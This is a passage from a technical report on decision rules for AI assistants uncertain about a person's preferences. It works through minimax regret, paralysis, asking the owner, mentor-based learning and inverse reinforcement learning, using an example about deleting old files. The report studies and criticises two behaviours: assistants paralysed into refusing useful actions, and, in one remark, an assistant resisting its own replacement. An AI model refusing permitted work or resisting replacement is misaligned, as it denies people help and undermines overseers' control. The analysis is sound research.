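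*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) lists further problems. Inaction is disastrous for a system driving a car on a highway. In a chaotic environment, every action leads to a very different future from inaction, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting. A penalty on all change also discourages improvements, such as a chemical plant's discovery of a free way to capture carbon dioxide. This last problem applies less to the unanimity rule, which permits any change that is not a loss under any plausible hypothesis.

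Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later described avoiding side effects as a game in which a person reveals the true goal only after the agent has started to act. The agent does best by maximising its expected performance over the plausible goals. In this version of the problem, the agent's caution therefore comes from averaging over goals, as long as the person will correct the agent later.

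### Typical behaviour and fixed thresholds

Past behaviour is a better baseline than inaction when somebody already does the job acceptably. If the owner archives old files every spring, the thresholds become 4, 3 and 2. Only archiving passes, and leaving the files alone now counts as failing to do the usual job. For the car on the highway, the baseline could be ordinary careful driving.

This baseline works only where the past is a good guide. In Lavaland it did best on maps that resembled the training maps. It also makes past behavior hard to improve on. Compressing the files is worth 9, 7 and 1 under the three hypotheses, so it fails because it falls one unit short of the baseline under hypothesis 3, although it is much better under the other two. When nobody has done the job before, experts can design a safe policy to serve as the baseline, but Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes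 time and isn't always feasible.

A fixed threshold doesn't depend on habits or on what happens by default. It suits limits stated in physical terms, such as "lose no photographs", because a lost photograph means the same thing under every hypothesis. A fixed amount of value is harder to justify, because values under different hypotheses can't be compared unless the hypotheses share a scale. With a threshold of 3, archiving fails under hypothesis 3, where its value is 2, but without a shared scale nobody can say whether that is less than its value of 3 under hypothesis 2. A fixed threshold can also permit a large loss when things are going well, as it did when the 50 added to hypothesis 3 let deletion pass.

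### The best achievable result

The most demanding baseline is the best result that any available policy could achieve under each hypothesis. A policy's *regret* under a hypothesis is how far it falls short of that result. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply the *minimax regret* rule to uncertain reward functions. The rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

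$$\min_p \max_{i \in H} \left( \max_{p'} V_i(p') - V_i(p) \right)$$

For the old files, the best achievable values are 10, 8 and 2.

| Action | Regret under hypothesis 1 | Under hypothesis 2 | Under hypothesis 3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Archive | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

The assistant archives the files, and whichever hypothesis is true, no other action would have been better by more than 6. Leaving the files alone scores badly because a missed gain counts as much as a loss of the same size. The rule is also a kind of unanimity rule. If the threshold under each hypothesis is the best achievable value minus an allowance $\delta$, then 6 is the smallest allowance that makes at least one of the three actions acceptable under every hypothesis.

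Regan and Boutilier prefer regret to maximin because regret penalises a policy under a hypothesis only if another policy would have done better under that hypothesis. Adding 50 to hypothesis 3's values raises the best achievable value by the same amount, so the regrets don't change. Rescaling does change them, and dividing hypothesis 3's values by ten reduces deletion's largest regret to 4.2, so the assistant deletes the files. Minimax regret therefore needs a common unit across hypotheses, as expected value does.

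A random policy is a bigger problem here than it was for the unanimity rule. Deleting the files with probability 1/8 and archiving them otherwise has a maximum regret of 5.25, which is lower than 6. Regan and Boutilier's formulation allows random policies, so their method would choose this one, even though its expected value under hypothesis 3 is −3.25, which is worse than leaving the files alone.

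Options that the assistant rejects can also affect its choice. If it can compress the files, it does so, because compressing has a largest regret of only 1. If it can also make extra copies of everything, which is worth −5, −4 and 12 under hypotheses 1, 2 and 3, the best achievable value under hypothesis 3 rises from 2 to 12. The largest regrets become 10 for archiving, 11 for compressing and 15 for making copies, so the assistant archives the files instead. With the default as the baseline, archiving and compressing are permitted whether or not the assistant can make copies.

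Regret is most useful for deciding what to ask. In the files example, the choice depends on whether hypothesis 3 is true, but not on how badly the owner wants space. Regan and Boutilier used regret to choose yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward was above some number. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, their method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, with 67.8% of the original uncertainty remaining. In a larger problem about allocating resources to servers, it asked about only 12% of the rewards, compared with 68% for a similar method based on maximin. The simulated users always answered correctly, which real users won't, and computing the exact minimax regret was feasible only for small problems.

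More recent support comes from work on *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns the wrong goal because it fits nearly all the training situations. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, a mouse that always runs to that corner gets close to the highest average reward. They prove that training for average reward can produce this mouse. Training for minimax regret can't, if it works as intended, because an adversary keeps choosing mazes where the mouse does worse than the best mouse would. Maximin may fail here because its adversary tends to choose mazes where even the best mouse does badly. In their experiments, training based on regret was more robust than training for average reward, although it sometimes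 produced the wrong goal too.

The guarantee doesn't carry over fully to preferences, because the assistant can't see which hypothesis is true the way the mouse can see which maze it is in. One policy can be optimal in every maze, so the mouse's lowest possible regret is zero, but the assistant can't avoid some regret. The mouse's training also relies on a correct reward signal in the unusual mazes, which is missing when nobody knows what the person wants.

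### Choosing a baseline

With the original three actions, the baselines compare as follows. An allowance of 6 is used for regret.

| Baseline | Thresholds | Permitted | What the hypotheses must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the files alone | 0, 0, 0 | leave alone, archive | the same default |
| The owner's usual practice | 4, 3, 2 | archive | the same record of past behaviour |
| A fixed value of 3 | 3, 3, 3 | nothing | a common zero and unit |
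| Within 6 of the best | 4, 2, −4 | archive | a common unit |

Some of the disagreement is about facts. If doing nothing is harmful, as it is when driving on a highway, it can't be the baseline. If gains and losses under different hypotheses have no common unit, minimax regret has no clear meaning, and normalising the values, as in variance voting, only imposes a common unit. Larger versions of the Lavaland comparison, with real people whose wishes the experimenters could check afterwards, would show how often each baseline leads to losses and how often to missed gains.

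Such experiments wouldn't show how much a missed gain matters compared with a loss. Minimax regret treats them as equal, while a baseline of inaction ignores missed gains. Ignoring missed gains is easier to defend for an assistant working on someone else's files. The owner gave it access to be better off than without it, and would probably forgive it sooner for leaving a disk too full than for losing the only copy of something. The case for ignoring missed gains is weaker when a system has already taken over a person's job, because that person relies on it to act.

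## When no action passes: paralysis and its remedies

An assistant that follows the unanimity rule may do nothing for someone who relies on it to act. *Paralysis* is the state in which the rule forbids everything, or everything but the default action. Supporters and critics of the rule disagree about how often paralysis occurs and whether it is a fault.

### Forms of paralysis

Suppose the plausible set for the old files includes hypothesis 4, under which the owner wants nothing moved, and a new hypothesis 5, under which the owner is counting on free space tonight for a recording that nobody can repeat.

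| Action | Hyp. 1 | Hyp. 2 | Hyp. 3 | Hyp. 4 | Hyp. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Archive | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Delete | 10 | 8 | −40 | −5 | 10 |

With a fixed threshold of 0, no action passes. Hypothesis 5 rules out leaving the files alone, hypothesis 4 rules out archiving them, and hypotheses 3 and 4 rule out deletion. This can happen whenever one hypothesis includes a duty to help and another includes a duty not to interfere. It is a particular danger with moral theories, which often have a fixed standard of permissibility, as Kira's four views about her dinner did.

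If each threshold is set to the value of leaving the files alone, at least one action always passes, because leaving them alone can't be worse than itself. Here it is the only action that passes, so the rule now gives an answer, but the owner still loses the recording if hypothesis 5 is true.

The rule can also permit some useful actions but reject better ones because they are unfamiliar, as when the cautious robot in *Inverse Reward Design* avoided a pot of gold. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme version called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and has no information about which is which. Trying either action risks permanent low reward, but avoiding both gives up the chance of permanent high reward.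 No decision rule can guarantee a good result here, and maximising expected value would only mean taking the gamble, so this form of paralysis is not peculiar to the unanimity rule.

### More hypotheses and longer plans

Adding a hypothesis never makes a forbidden action permissible. If $A(H)$ is the set of policies that pass under every hypothesis in $H$, then adding a hypothesis $h$ gives

$$A(H \cup \{h\}) = A(H) \cap \{p : V_h(p) \ge t_h\} \subseteq A(H)$$

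as long as the other thresholds stay the same. Suppose a useful action has a 95% chance of passing under each hypothesis, independently of the others. It then has a 60% chance of passing under ten hypotheses and only a 0.6% chance of passing under a hundred. Hypotheses about one person tend to resemble each other, so the real decline is slower. But the safety guarantees in earlier sections need a long list of hypotheses, and a long list is what causes paralysis. The exploding-bandit guardrail rejected almost every arm when its plausible set was large.

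If harm at any step is permanent, long plans are more likely than single actions to fail a safety threshold. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives each step a probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened so far, and multiplies these to get the probability for the whole plan. If each step is 99% safe and the threshold is 95%, a plan of five steps passes at 95.1%, but a plan of six fails at 94.1%. A plan of a hundred steps is 37% safe. Where losses are reversible and gains can make up for them, a longer plan may pass even though some of its steps would fail alone.

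### Asking the owner

Suppose the assistant has only the first three hypotheses, and can ask a question that reveals which one is true but reduces the value of the outcome by 1. After asking, it deletes the files if hypothesis 1 or 2 is true and archives them if hypothesis 3 is true, which gives values of 9, 7 and 1. The average is 7.6, compared with 4.4 for deleting the files without asking and 3.5 for archiving them without asking. Asking passes under all three hypotheses, and would still pass if it reduced the value by any amount up to 2.

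If hypothesis 4 is in the set, asking fails. Under that hypothesis, the best the assistant can do after asking is leave the files alone, which is worth −1 because the question interrupts the owner. With the earlier probability of 1% for hypothesis 4, following the rule gives up an average value of 7.5 to spare the owner one interruption. Any penalty above zero for asking has the same effect. The author suggests the obvious repair, which is to exempt questions from the rule and limit their number separately.

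The owner's answer can also be wrong. Suppose hypothesis 3 is true, but the owner has forgotten about the irreplaceable files and approves deletion with probability $e$. Asking is then worth $2 - 42e - 1$, so it fails if $e$ is above 1/42, or about 2.4%. An owner who approves requests out of habit could easily make this mistake more often than that.

An assistant with many uncertainties has to choose which ones to ask about. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, studied a robot that has to cross a building and turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening doors. The robot classes each such feature of the building as free to change, locked, or unknown, and treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. This amounts to a unanimity rule over every way of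 dividing the unknown features into free and locked ones, so ten unknown features give 1,024 hypotheses.

The robot chooses its question in two stages:

1. It works out which unknown features are *relevant*, meaning that its best route would change them under some possible set of answers. A box that no good route would disturb is not worth asking about.
2. It picks at most $k$ relevant features to ask about in a single question. For each possible question, it finds the case in which a different question would have led to the greatest improvement over this one, and it chooses the question for which this largest shortfall is smallest.

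Suppose that crossing the carpet would save 6 minutes and moving a box would save 4, and the robot may ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the box is free, a shortfall of 4 minutes. Asking about the box could leave a shortfall of 6 minutes, so the robot asks about the carpet.

In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets on a small grid, the method matched an exhaustive search for the best question and took much less time as $k$ grew. A greedy method did well when $k$ was small but fell behind as $k$ increased, until the robot could ask about nearly everything. A badly chosen question can't make the robot unsafe, because the robot still changes only what the user has approved. The grids always included one route without carpets, so the robot was never paralysed to begin with.

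In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) drop that assumption. They call staying in place trivially safe, so they also require the robot to reach the switch. The robot keeps asking until it finds a permitted route or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user.

The order of the questions affects how many are needed. In one of their examples, both routes change feature 1, the upper route also changes feature 2, and the lower route also changes feature 3. The probabilities that the features are free to change are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, respectively. Asking about feature 1 first ends the questioning half the time, because neither route is allowed if feature 1 is locked. This order takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 when starting with the feature most likely to be free on the route most likely to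 be allowed. On random grids with up to 14 carpets, their best methods asked nearly as few questions as the optimal strategy, which took about 41 seconds to compute each question on the largest grids.

These experiments make a good case for asking, but they assume that the user always answers correctly and that the robot knows every feature the user might care about. A user may also tolerate some uncertainty. Regan and Boutilier let the questions stop once the worst-case regret has fallen to an acceptable level, instead of continuing until no uncertainty remains.

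### Tolerating small losses

A designer could also lower every threshold by a small amount $\varepsilon$, so that a policy passes if $V_i(p) \ge t_i - \varepsilon$. This analysis is original to this report. With a fixed threshold of 0 and $\varepsilon = 1$, archiving passes under all five hypotheses. Asking, which lowers value by 1, now passes too, while deletion still fails by a wide margin.

Raising the tolerance until an action passes is a form of maximin, because the first action to pass is the one whose worst margin relative to the thresholds is highest. Across the five hypotheses, the worst margins are −20 for leaving the files alone, −1 for archiving and −40 for deletion, so archiving passes first.

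A tolerance reintroduces the need for a common unit, because multiplying hypothesis 4's values by ten would make archiving fail. A better tolerance would mean the same thing under every hypothesis, for example "nothing that the owner can't reverse in ten minutes". Small losses can also add up, so the tolerance should cover the whole task. If the assistant handles 50 folders and the tolerance allows a loss of 1 on each, the owner could lose 50 in total.

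### Requiring less agreement

Economists have compared decision rules by how often they leave two options unranked. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, describe this as a trade-off between conviction and decisiveness. They illustrate it with basketball scouts, who often judge young players by their "ceiling" and "floor", the best and worst careers they might have. A scout could rank one player above another only if the first player's floor is above the second's ceiling. This rule would single out a rare talent like Victor Wembanyama, but it might not rank anyone in an ordinary year.

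*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* proposes this very strict standard. Bewley's rule is less strict because it compares two options under one scenario at a time. Bardier and colleagues propose a still weaker rule, *hope-and-prepare*, under which one option ranks above another if both its worst case and its best case are better.

At the other extreme, an action could pass if it is acceptable under just one hypothesis. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) studies rules between that extreme and Bewley's. Such a rule uses several sets of hypotheses, and an action passes if it is acceptable under every hypothesis in at least one set. If the sets are all the possible groups of four hypotheses out of five, an action passes when it is acceptable under at least four hypotheses.

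For the five hypotheses about the files, with leaving them alone as the baseline, the rules give these results:

| Standard | Archive | Delete |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case beats the default's best case | no | no |
| At least as good under every hypothesis | no | no |
| Better worst case and better best case | yes | no |
| At least as good under four of the five | yes | no |
| At least as good under one hypothesis | yes | yes |

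Hope-and-prepare permits archiving because archiving has a worst value of −1 and a best of 4, while leaving the files alone has a worst of −20 and a best of 0. Without hypothesis 5, the default would be worth 0 under every hypothesis, and hope-and-prepare would forbid archiving, as Bewley's rule does. It therefore helps only when the default is risky. It also requires the hypotheses to share a scale. If deletion were worth −19 under hypothesis 3 instead of −40, hope-and-prepare would permit it.

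Accepting an action because a single hypothesis favors it can make the assistant cycle among options. Suppose option A is worth 1 under each of two hypotheses, option B is worth 0 under the first and 3 under the second, and option C is worth 2 under each. The second hypothesis justifies switching from C to B, and the first then justifies switching from B to A, which is worse than C under both hypotheses. In economists' terms, this rule is complete, because it can always rank two options, but it is not transitive.

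The panel rules can lack both properties. Nakamura and Yanagita show that a panel rule can rank every pair of options if it also passes an option when each panel contains at least one hypothesis in favour. For the old files, this addition would permit deletion, because every group of four includes hypothesis 1, 2 or 5. The four-out-of-five rule works better here without the addition. But even that rule may overrule the one true hypothesis, and splitting one hypothesis into several changes the count.

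### Learning from a mentor

An agent that can't find an acceptable action could let a human choose. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealised agent around this. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at each step it does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a number $\beta$, such as 0.95.
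2. It finds the policy whose worst value over these models is highest.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and estimates what the mentor would achieve.
4. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds the worst-case value by a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

The last step turns one form of paralysis into a request for help. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent probably respects precedent. Take any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the erasure of a photo folder. Now consider a model that agrees with the true one until $E$ happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. All the evidence so far fits this model as well as it fits the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays in the agent's set, so causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent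 then prefers something else or turns to the mentor. If $w_E$ is the prior probability of the pessimistic model, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

If $w_E$ is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99995$. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, though there are technical limits on how hard it may be to detect.

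The same argument applies to beneficial events, because some model predicts disaster after those too. In the long run, however, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can even do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

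The theory is impressive, but the agent can be computed only with very simple models, and the results on performance and asking don't establish how long the learning takes. Cohen and Hutter mention a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which planning for the very worst case did more harm than good. Their agent also sees its reward at every step, which an assistant usually can't do.

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues study an agent that never sees its payoffs and learns only from what a mentor does when asked. They prove that, in general, any such agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or, in the worst case, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, the agent can ask less and less often while its total added risk goes to zero.

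Both results assume that what the mentor does in one situation is a good guide to similar ones. If the owner archived last year's invoices, the assistant can probably archive this year's. The assumption fails if a folder of irreplaceable photographs looks to the assistant just like a folder of temporary images.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward when some mistakes are permanent. The agent's average shortfall from the mentor goes to zero, and so does how often it asks for help. They point out that Cohen and Hutter's guarantee measures the agent's performance only from its current situation, so an agent that has entered Hell counts as successful if it does as well as anyone could there.

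The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The bound on the total shortfall over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall per step falls to about 3% of its initial size after a million steps with one dimension, but only to about 53% with ten.

### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

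If a policy is already known to be acceptable, the agent can move away from it gradually. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, combine a safe policy $\pi_0$ with a new policy $\pi$ that promises better results but might break the user's limits. In a situation $x$, the combined policy takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big)$$

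The combined policy matches the safe policy when $\beta$ is very small and the new policy when $\beta$ is very large. Suppose the safe policy leaves the files alone 30% of the time, archives them 69% of the time and deletes them 1% of the time, while the new policy leaves them alone 1% of the time, archives them 9% of the time and deletes them 90% of the time. The combined policy then deletes the files about 1.3% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 17% at $\beta = 2$.

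The user sets a limit $\alpha$ on the average loss, and the method finds a suitable $\beta$ from past experience:

1. Record the actions taken under the safe policy and the loss from each, which must lie between 0 and some maximum $B$.
2. Start with a small $\beta$ and estimate the combined policy's average loss, giving more weight to recorded actions that it would take more often than the safe policy did.
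3. Include an allowance for the next action, as if it would cause the maximum loss $B$.
4. Raise $\beta$ step by step and stop before the estimate first exceeds $\alpha$.

It would be simpler to estimate the loss of many policies and choose the boldest one that looks safe. But that favours policies whose estimates are too low by luck. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss under their method is at most

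$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much, in relative terms, the chosen $\beta$ depends on any single observation. If $B = 1$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound is 0.069. The proof requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

In one experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in three datasets where some records were off limits. It kept violations at the target of 20% while its predictions improved, and it sometimes predicted better than a version without the limit. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of the model's proposals were soon unusable. Moderate control slightly improved the final results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

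These results suggest that the benefits of caution can sometimes offset its drawbacks, but the "moderate" settings in the second experiment allowed more than 60% of proposals to fail. That failure rate is acceptable for simulated molecules but not for someone's files. Prinster and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee holds only on average over situations, and only while the mix of situations stays the same. An average loss below 5% could still mean that one owner in 25 loses everything. The method is therefore better suited to a service that makes many similar, recoverable decisions than to a single irreversible decision. It also can't help an assistant whose only safe policy is to leave everything alone, because that policy produces no data on what happens when files are moved.

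### Is stopping a fault?

Defenders of the rule can argue that an agent should stop when it doesn't know whether an action is acceptable and the harm would be permanent. As Plaut and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper, a self-driving car can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. A refusal can also be useful. When the robot in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues proves that no permitted route exists, the user learns that the goal and the restrictions conflict, and can change one of them.

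Critics can answer that delay also harms people, such as the owner under hypothesis 5 or the passengers in a car that never merges onto the highway. They can add that if an assistant rarely acts, people will replace it with a less careful one. The second argument and the calculation that follows are the author's own.

Suppose the set contains hypotheses 1 to 4, and a refusal leads the owner to switch, with probability $r$, to an assistant that deletes the files. Under hypothesis 4, refusing is worth $-5r$ and archiving is worth −1, so archiving is at least as good if $r$ is at least 20%. Under the other three hypotheses, archiving is at least as good as refusing if $r$ is at most 37.5%. Archiving therefore passes under all four hypotheses when $r$ is between 20% and 37.5%. The original rule forbade it only because the default of 0 assumed that nothing would happen after a refusal.

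If the assistant were allowed to estimate $r$ itself, it could use this argument to justify almost anything. An assistant that counts its own replacement as a harm also has a reason to resist being replaced. The designer should therefore make the estimate in advance, using records of how often people abandon cautious assistants and what happens to those people's files afterwards. People may also take an agent offline after it causes harm, as Prinster and colleagues note, which can give the agent a reason to be more cautious.

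## Where the hypotheses come from

The unanimity rule protects the owner of the old files only if the list includes the right hypotheses, but a list that is too long leaves the assistant unable to act. The two main ways to build a list from someone's behaviour are to sample reward functions from a posterior and to describe every reward function that fits the behaviour. People or language models can also write the hypotheses down directly.

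### Sampling reward functions

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ramachandran and Amir gave it a Bayesian form in 2007. They assume that the person is trying to collect as much reward as possible, is not experimenting, and follows the same policy throughout. If $D$ is a record of states $s_t$ and the actions $a_t$ taken in them, the posterior is

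$$P(r \mid D) \;\propto\; P(r)\prod_{t} \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_r(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\sum_{a}\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_r(s_t,a)\big)}$$

Here $Q^*_r(s,a)$ is the total reward, under $r$, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. As before, $\beta$ measures the person's reliability.

Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws reward functions from this posterior by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk that visits each reward function in proportion to its probability:

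1. Start at a random reward function on a grid of possible values, and find its best policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random.
3. Check whether the old policy is still the best one. If not, update it, which usually takes only a few steps.
4. Move to the neighbour if it is more probable. If it is only a third as probable, move with probability 1/3, and otherwise stay put.
5. Repeat until the walk has settled, and use the functions it visits as the sample.

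In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method came much closer to the true rewards than an earlier method that returned a single reward function.

PolicyWalk is slow because it may have to solve a planning problem at every step. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) reverses the calculation by proposing the long-run values first and getting the rewards by subtraction. If an action is worth 5 in total, the best continuation is worth 3, and later rewards count for 0.9 as much, the immediate reward is $5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 2.3$. This sampler scaled better than PolicyWalk and also worked with continuous states.

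*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticises earlier samplers for assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of hand-designed features. If no feature records which company stores the files, no sampled reward will include a concern about privacy, however fast the sampler is.

The prior matters most where there are no data. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone with no information, a bell-shaped or similarly peaked prior if most states hardly matter, and a prior with peaks at both extremes if a few states are goals. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the data contain no evidence about lava. Under a uniform prior, each sampled reward function has a 10% chance of giving lava a reward below −0.8, so 30 samples include at least one such function about 96% of the time. Under a bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25, 30 samples include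 one only about 2% of the time. The robot's caution about lava therefore depends almost entirely on the prior, which its designer may have chosen for convenience.

### Every reward function that fits

The second approach avoids a prior. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. For a task with a fixed number of steps, a function $r$ is in the set exactly when it can be written as

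$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big] - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s\}$$

where $h$ is the step, $s'$ is the next state, $V$ is any function of the state that is zero after the last step, and $A$ is any penalty that is never negative. To estimate the set, their algorithm tries every action in every state equally often, counts where each one leads and what the expert does, and puts these estimates into the formula. Halving the error takes about four times as many trials.

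Suppose the owner has always archived old files. In this one-step problem, the feasible set contains every reward function that ranks archiving at least as high as both deleting the files and leaving them alone. If leaving them alone is the baseline, the unanimity rule permits archiving but forbids deletion, because some functions in the set rank deletion below the baseline. The assistant may therefore archive the files as the owner does, leave them alone, or choose between the two at random.

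*Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes all the functions in the feasible set as equally plausible candidates. An agent that maximises expected value would also need probabilities for them, but the unanimity rule can use the set as it is. The set always includes a constant reward function, under which the person doesn't care about anything. This function is a problem for researchers who want to pick out one informative function, but it never leads to a veto, because it gives every action the same value as the default.

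Gaps in the data are more serious. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) considers an expert whose behaviour is unknown in at least one state at every step. Only almost constant reward functions are then certain to fit whatever the expert does in those states. A cautious assistant should instead use the larger set of functions that *might* fit, since leaving out the true function is more dangerous than including false ones.

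Real people also make mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that adding imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one can shrink the set considerably. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without the optimal one. They give each demonstrator $k$ an error bound $\epsilon_k$ and keep a reward function only if, for every $k$,

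$$\max_{p} V_r(p) - V_r(p_k) \le \epsilon_k$$

where $p_k$ is the demonstrator's policy. Each new demonstrator can only remove functions from the set.

They tested this on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They selected one reward function from the set and measured how far the truly optimal policy scored below the best policy under that function. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that fits one reward function to all the data, it stayed near 0.55. In a test with a small language model and five demonstrators who could each use one arithmetic tool, the learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for a near miss about 75% of the time.

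The true reward function stays in the set only if the error bounds are correct. For example, the owner may once have deleted a similar batch of files. Deleting them was the best choice under hypotheses 1 and 2, but under hypothesis 3, where some files are irreplaceable, it scored 42 less than the best choice. Any bound below 42 removes hypothesis 3. If the owner was just careless that day, the assistant would then be free to repeat the mistake. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them while monitoring performance on validation data. That is a reasonable way to improve predictions, but it no longer guarantees that the true reward function stays in the set.

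### Hypotheses from people and language models

A person can write down in a minute a preference, such as "never delete photographs", that would take years to infer from their behaviour. Lists of moral theories are also written down directly. Kira's four views about dinner come from philosophical argument, and no one could have inferred them from a record of her past meals. But such a list contains only what its writers thought of. Kira's list, for example, includes no view on which a dish is objectionable because of how the restaurant treats its staff.

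A language model can produce a much longer list. One possible procedure, which is the author's own suggestion, has four steps:

1. Describe the request and the available actions, and ask the model for many different reasons why the person might object to each action.
2. Merge the reasons that come to the same thing, so that repetition doesn't inflate a hypothesis's probability and splitting doesn't reduce it.
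3. Turn each reason into a limit, or into values for the available actions.
4. Update the probabilities on what the person has said and done, and drop the least likely hypotheses.

For the last step, the assistant has to treat words as evidence. Jeon and colleagues do this by linking each sentence to the behaviours that would satisfy it. A sentence's reward is the average reward of those behaviours, and people are more likely to say sentences with higher rewards. Either deleting or archiving the files would satisfy "make some room", so its reward is 7 under hypothesis 1 and −19 under hypothesis 3. An owner with irreplaceable files would be more likely to say "archive these", which has a reward of 2. The inference depends on which sentences the assistant thinks the owner was choosing between, and Jeon and colleagues warn that such unstated sets of options are easy to get wrong.

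The model's suggestions are not independent. It will propose lost photographs a hundred times and may never propose a pending lawsuit, so a list of a thousand reasons may cover little more than a list of fifty.

### A reward function and its opposite

It would be natural to start with every possible hypothesis and let behaviour and a preference for simple explanations do the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails. They explain a person's policy $\pi$ by a pair: a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$. Their argument runs as follows:

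1. Take any pair that fits, and run it to obtain the policy $\pi$.
2. Three empty explanations can now be built from $\pi$. In the first, the person follows $\pi$ whatever the rewards are, and the rewards are all zero. In the second, the person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else. The third reverses the second, so the person always picks the worst action and the rewards have the opposite sign.
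3. Each takes only a few extra lines of code, so all three are nearly as simple as the simplest explanation that fits.
4. A realistic explanation has to describe the person's biases in detail, including, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It is therefore longer, and a preference for simplicity counts against it.
5. Define the opposite planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so a person who wants the reverse of everything and always fails to get it fits the data just as well. This explanation is about as simple as the realistic one.

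The fourth step is a conjecture with informal support. The other steps hold in any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can.

The fifth step is fatal to a unanimity rule with an unrestricted set. If both $R$ and $-R$ are in the set and the threshold is the value of the default action $d$, a policy $q$ must satisfy

$$V_R(q) \ge V_R(d) \quad\text{and}\quad -V_R(q) \ge -V_R(d)$$

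which is possible only if $V_R(q) = V_R(d)$. Archiving is worth 4 under hypothesis 1 and −4 under its opposite, so it fails. The only policies that pass are those that make no difference. Averaging doesn't help either, because two opposite hypotheses with equal probabilities cancel out and every action ties. If every reward function is possible, Armstrong and Mindermann add, then for any policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

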